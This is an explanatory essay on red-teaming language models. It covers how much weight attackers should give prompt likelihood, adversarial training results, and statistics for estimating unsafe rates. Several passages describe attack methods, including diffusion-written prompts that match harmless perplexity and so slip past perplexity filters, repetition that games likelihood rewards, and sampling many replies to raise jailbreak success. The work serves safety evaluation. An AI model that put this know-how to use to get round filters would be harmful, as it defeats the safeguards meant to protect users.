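OpenAI replays recent conversations with a new model, so the prompt frequencies come from real traffic. Common kinds of prompt appear often in the sample, so one random reply per conversation is enough to estimate the average unsafe rate. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of bad behaviour whose rates in real traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

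That average is weak evidence about any single prompt. To find out whether likely prompts are individually more dangerous, a researcher would have to take prompts from real traffic, score their likelihood under the target model, and estimate each one's unsafe rate with a method that can measure rates far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues suggest part of this as future work, namely modeling the harmless prompts that users send and estimating how often they draw unsafe output.

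## How much weight to give likelihood when building a red-teaming system

How strongly a red-teaming system should favour likely prompts depends on what the prompts are for, and for some purposes it should give likelihood no weight.

### Four purposes

A developer who wants to know the worst a model can do should ignore likelihood. An attacker can paste in a strange string as easily as an ordinary sentence, and rewarding likely text weakens the search, as it did in the GPT-2 ablation.

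Estimating harm in normal use requires likely prompts, meaning prompts that are common among users, so the team needs conversation logs or a generator that imitates them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for traffic that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, but the formula assumes that harmless prompts never draw a harmful reply. It can therefore estimate only the harm from deliberate misuse, and would miss failures such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's remarks about migrants in reply to questions about Paris.

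Likely prompts are also necessary for testing a filter that blocks high-perplexity text, since only prompts that are likely under the filter's own model will get through. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes attacks that probably would. They are written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in a gap anywhere in a text and so can write a prompt to fit a given reply. The paper reports that these attacks had about the same perplexity under the target as harmless prompts from UltraChat. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many ordinary users' prompts. The team should also test the filter on harmless but unusual text, such as code and web addresses, to see how much it blocks by mistake.

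The remaining purpose is making examples for safety training, and here the case for likely prompts is unsettled.

### Do likely attacks make better training data?

Hardy and colleagues argue that likelier prompts are more useful as negative examples in training, citing evidence that models learn more in pretraining from text with low perplexity. That evidence may not carry over, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while a negative example teaches it what to avoid.

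The way GPT-2 was retrained suggests a better argument for favoring likely prompts. Training it to prefer an untuned model's text to an attacker's lowers the relative probability of the attacker's text. This could noticeably change GPT-2's output if it would otherwise have written that text once in 10,000 attempts. At once in 10³⁰ attempts, nothing would change unless the training also affected likelier text. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the user supplies the prompt and safety training mainly adjusts the reply.

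The GPT-2 experiment can't test this, because Hardy and colleagues didn't train a comparison copy on unlikely prefixes. Its results may also be mislabelled. The final version of the paper labels them as unsafe scores, but the same figures appear in the third version, so they are probably Detoxify's toxicity scores.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse prompts that a diffusion model had written to fit harmful replies, sampling 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour and keeping 16. A model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of later attacks of the same type, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. Even a model trained on a single effective prompt for each behaviour resisted 46%.

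Hu and colleagues call the effective prompts "high-likelihood", meaning that they make the harmful reply likely. They did not select prompts by the probability of the prompt itself. All the prompts also came from one generator, so the two sets may have been about equally natural. The comparison is good evidence that effective prompts make better training data, but it doesn't show whether likely prompts do.

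Their main results are more directly relevant to natural wording. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training, and how often the model complied with requests from XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Training | Natural-sounding attacks | Random changes to letters | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 99% | 66% |
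| Perturbed embeddings | 88% | 0% | 46% |
| Optimized strings and perturbed embeddings | 77% | 2% | 46% |
| Natural-sounding prompts | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Natural-sounding prompts and perturbed embeddings | 32% | 0% | 46% |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and perturbing them during training imitates an attack without writing any text.

Training on natural-sounding prompts alone protected models well against natural-sounding attacks but gave almost no protection against scrambled ones. Training on perturbed embeddings did the reverse. This is partly expected, because the diffusion method produced both the natural-sounding training prompts and the natural-sounding attacks, although the harmful requests came from different collections. Still, training on only one kind of text evidently leaves gaps in protection. All the trained models also complied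 with fewer XSTest requests, a drawback that Hardy and colleagues did not measure for GPT-2.

To test the effect of likelihood fairly, an experimenter would train one model on each of two sets of prompts with equal unsafe rates but different log perplexities, then try likely attacks, unlikely attacks and harmless requests on both models. The less likely set couldn't simply be prompts from an attacker with a likelihood weight of zero, since those tend to be more effective as well as less likely. Without such a test, a mixture of likely and unlikely prompts is the safer choice for a chatbot that will face both.

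### Ways to impose likelihood

Adding likelihood to the attacker's reward, as in *ASTPrompter*, takes little extra computation per prompt because the target only has to score the prompt, not generate text. However, the team needs access to the target's token probabilities, and each new weight on likelihood requires another training run, which took 10,000 steps in Hardy and colleagues' experiments. The reward also doesn't guarantee that any single prompt will be likely, because enough harm can make up for very unlikely wording.

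Log perplexity is an average over tokens, so an attacker can also lower it by repeating itself. Suppose a ten-token insult has a log perplexity of 4. Once the insult is in the text, the target can easily predict further copies, so each repeated token might add only 0.1 to the total negative log probability. Four copies then have a log perplexity of (40 + 3)/40, or about 1.1, even though the total has risen from 40 to 43. Rewarding total log probability would remove the incentive to repeat, but it would favour very short prompts.

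Thompson and Sklar (2024) ran into this problem in *FLRT*. They added a penalty for repeated tokens and averaged the scores of several models to catch nonsense that only one model rates as likely. Averaging alone wouldn't stop repetition, since most language models assign high probability to repeated text.

Other fixes also have gaps. *GenBreak* (2025), which tests image generators, penalized prompts that a classifier recognized as gibberish. The classifier missed prompts full of misplaced punctuation, so *GenBreak* also needed explicit rules about symbols. A reward for variety helps with another kind of repetition, in which the attacker keeps writing the same prompt. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed this reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same garbled string of names.

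The weight can also change during training. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) penalized its attacker heavily at first for drifting from a reference model, then relaxed the penalty. Keeping the penalty fixed made the prompts less varied and the replies less toxic. But the reference model was an earlier stage of the attacker, so the penalty did not measure likelihood under the target.

With a hard threshold, a prompt gets no reward unless its log perplexity is below a cutoff, so harmful output can't make up for an unlikely prompt. But the attacker learns nothing from a prompt that narrowly fails, which is a serious problem early in training if few prompts pass. It also gets no extra reward for writing prompts likelier than the cutoff requires. *RedRFT* (2025) uses a threshold for evaluation, counting a toxic result only if the prompt's gibberish score is low enough. It also limits prompts to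 ten tokens, mainly to restrict the attacker and save memory. A limit like this also makes log perplexities easier to compare.

Filtering afterwards leaves the attacker unchanged and discards its unlikely prompts. Hardy and colleagues call this "highly expensive", but the compute it takes depends on how many prompts pass. Suppose an attacker's prompts have a mean log perplexity of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About one prompt in nine passes a cutoff of 3, but only one in 160 passes a cutoff of 2. The team can discard prompts before the target replies to them, so filtering at a rate of one in nine may well take less compute than another training run. A more serious drawback is that the attacker may hardly ever write the likely, harmful prompts the team wants.

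The remaining option is to sample from a prior and favour the harmful prompts. This avoids much of the pressure towards strange wording, but most samples may be harmless. Hu and colleagues discarded 98.4% of theirs. Favouring harmful prompts also changes how often each kind of prompt appears, so a team can't use the resulting set to estimate harm in normal use without reweighting it. A prior also misses kinds of prompts that were absent from its training data.

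A hard likelihood threshold is the obvious choice for testing a filter, because the filter supplies the cutoff. A prior based on user logs suits estimates of normal use. A reward term is most useful when the team wants to see what it gives up by favoring likely prompts, because it can train attackers with several weights on likelihood and compare them.

### Choosing a likelihood weight

Suppose a team has trained four attackers and wants either to find the worst case or to test a filter that blocks prompts with a log perplexity above 4. In this invented example, the log perplexities of each attacker's prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, and all prompts from the same attacker are equally likely to draw unsafe output.

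| Likelihood weight | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe rate without filter | Prompts that pass | Unsafe replies per 100 prompts with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 70% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 50% | 43% | 22 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 30% | 80% | 24 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 8% | 95% | 8 |

For the worst case, a weight of zero is best, provided the attacker hasn't converged on a single trick. For the filter, the best weight is 0.3, but 0.1 is close enough that a real experiment might not show a difference. If the filter's cutoff were 5, the best weight would be 0.1, with 47 unsafe replies per 100 prompts.

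None of these weights, not even 1, would give an estimate of harm in normal use, because none of the attackers imitates users.

### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more prompts and drawing more outputs for each. If T is the total number of outputs and M the number per prompt, the variance of the estimated average unsafe rate is

(M × V_between + V_within) / T

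where V_between is the variance of the unsafe rate from one prompt to another, and V_within is the average variance among outputs for the same prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form for a different quantity and concludes that one output per prompt is best if new prompts cost nothing.

Suppose 5% of prompts draw unsafe output 40% of the time and the rest never do. The average unsafe rate is 2%, V_between is 0.0076 and V_within is 0.012. With 10,000 outputs, the choices are:

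| Outputs per prompt | Prompts tested | Standard error of the average | Dangerous prompts caught at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.14 points | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.30 points | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.88 points | 5 |

One output per prompt gives the best estimate and catches the most dangerous prompts, even though it misses 60% of those it tests.

The best number of outputs per prompt rises with the compute needed to make a prompt. If a new prompt takes as much compute as c outputs, that number is the square root of c × V_within / V_between. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the compute used by five attacks that improve a prompt step by step. One step took between 35 and 392 times as much compute as drawing another 256-token reply. For an attack where that ratio is 92, the formula gives about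 12 outputs for a prompt that took one step and about 190 for one that took 250 steps.

Beyer and colleagues had a different goal, to draw at least one harmful reply, but they also concluded that attackers usually sample too few replies. Attackers could match the original attacks' harm with the least compute by sampling 100 to 200 replies per prompt and taking fewer steps to improve the prompt. With the same amount of compute, sampling more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

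Several outputs per prompt are also necessary for predicting what repeated attempts will achieve, because single outputs don't show how much the unsafe rate varies between prompts. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their forecast is

share still unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

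where a request is "unbroken" if every reply so far has been safe, and α is a constant estimated from the data. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000.

Using 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, Feng and colleagues forecast the share broken after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's measured rate directly was off by 12 points. That method assumes that a request not broken in 100 attempts will never be broken. Feng and colleagues' basic formula instead assumes that every request is eventually broken, although they also give a version for requests that never are. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request estimated the curve almost as accurately as 1,000.

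*Position* (2025), which covers AI evaluation more generally, recommends using at least three phrasings of each question, and then as many questions as the budget allows. This is a sensible default when wording matters, because three phrasings are enough to show roughly how much the result depends on wording.

Stopping rules need more caution. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 outputs per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This works for prompts that fail often, but a prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of producing 50 safe outputs in a row, in which case its estimate would settle at zero.

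A team can get much of both benefits by working in two stages. In the example, it could draw one output for each of 8,000 prompts, which would raise the standard error only from 0.14 to 0.16 points. About 160 prompts would draw unsafe output. The team could then pick 20 of these at random and draw 100 more outputs for each. It should exclude the original unsafe output from each prompt's rate, because that output is the reason the prompt was picked. To test whether likelihood matters, the team should also test similar numbers of prompts in each likelihood bin, then weight the bins by their true sizes when calculating the average.

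### What to report

A report on likelihood and unsafe output should include:

- **The model that scored likelihood.** The report should also say whether the score took earlier turns of the conversation into account, since they can make an otherwise surprising line predictable.
- **Prefix length in tokens, for each likelihood bin.** Otherwise readers can't convert a gap in log perplexity into a ratio of probabilities, or tell whether the likelier prefixes are simply longer. The share of repeated tokens would help to expose text that games the average.
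- **The unsafe rate by likelihood bin, separately for each generator.** A single pooled rate for each bin can reverse the relationship that holds within every generator.
- **The number of prefixes and unsafe outputs in each bin.** These counts would have settled whether the bars in Hardy and colleagues' perplexity plot show rates or totals, and they let readers see which bins are too small to trust.
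- **The number of outputs per prefix.** The report should say whether "unsafe rate" means the share of outputs that were unsafe or the share of prefixes that drew at least one unsafe output. In Beyer and colleagues' tests with one gradient-based attack, Gemma 3 1B seemed safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one output per prompt and less safe with 50.
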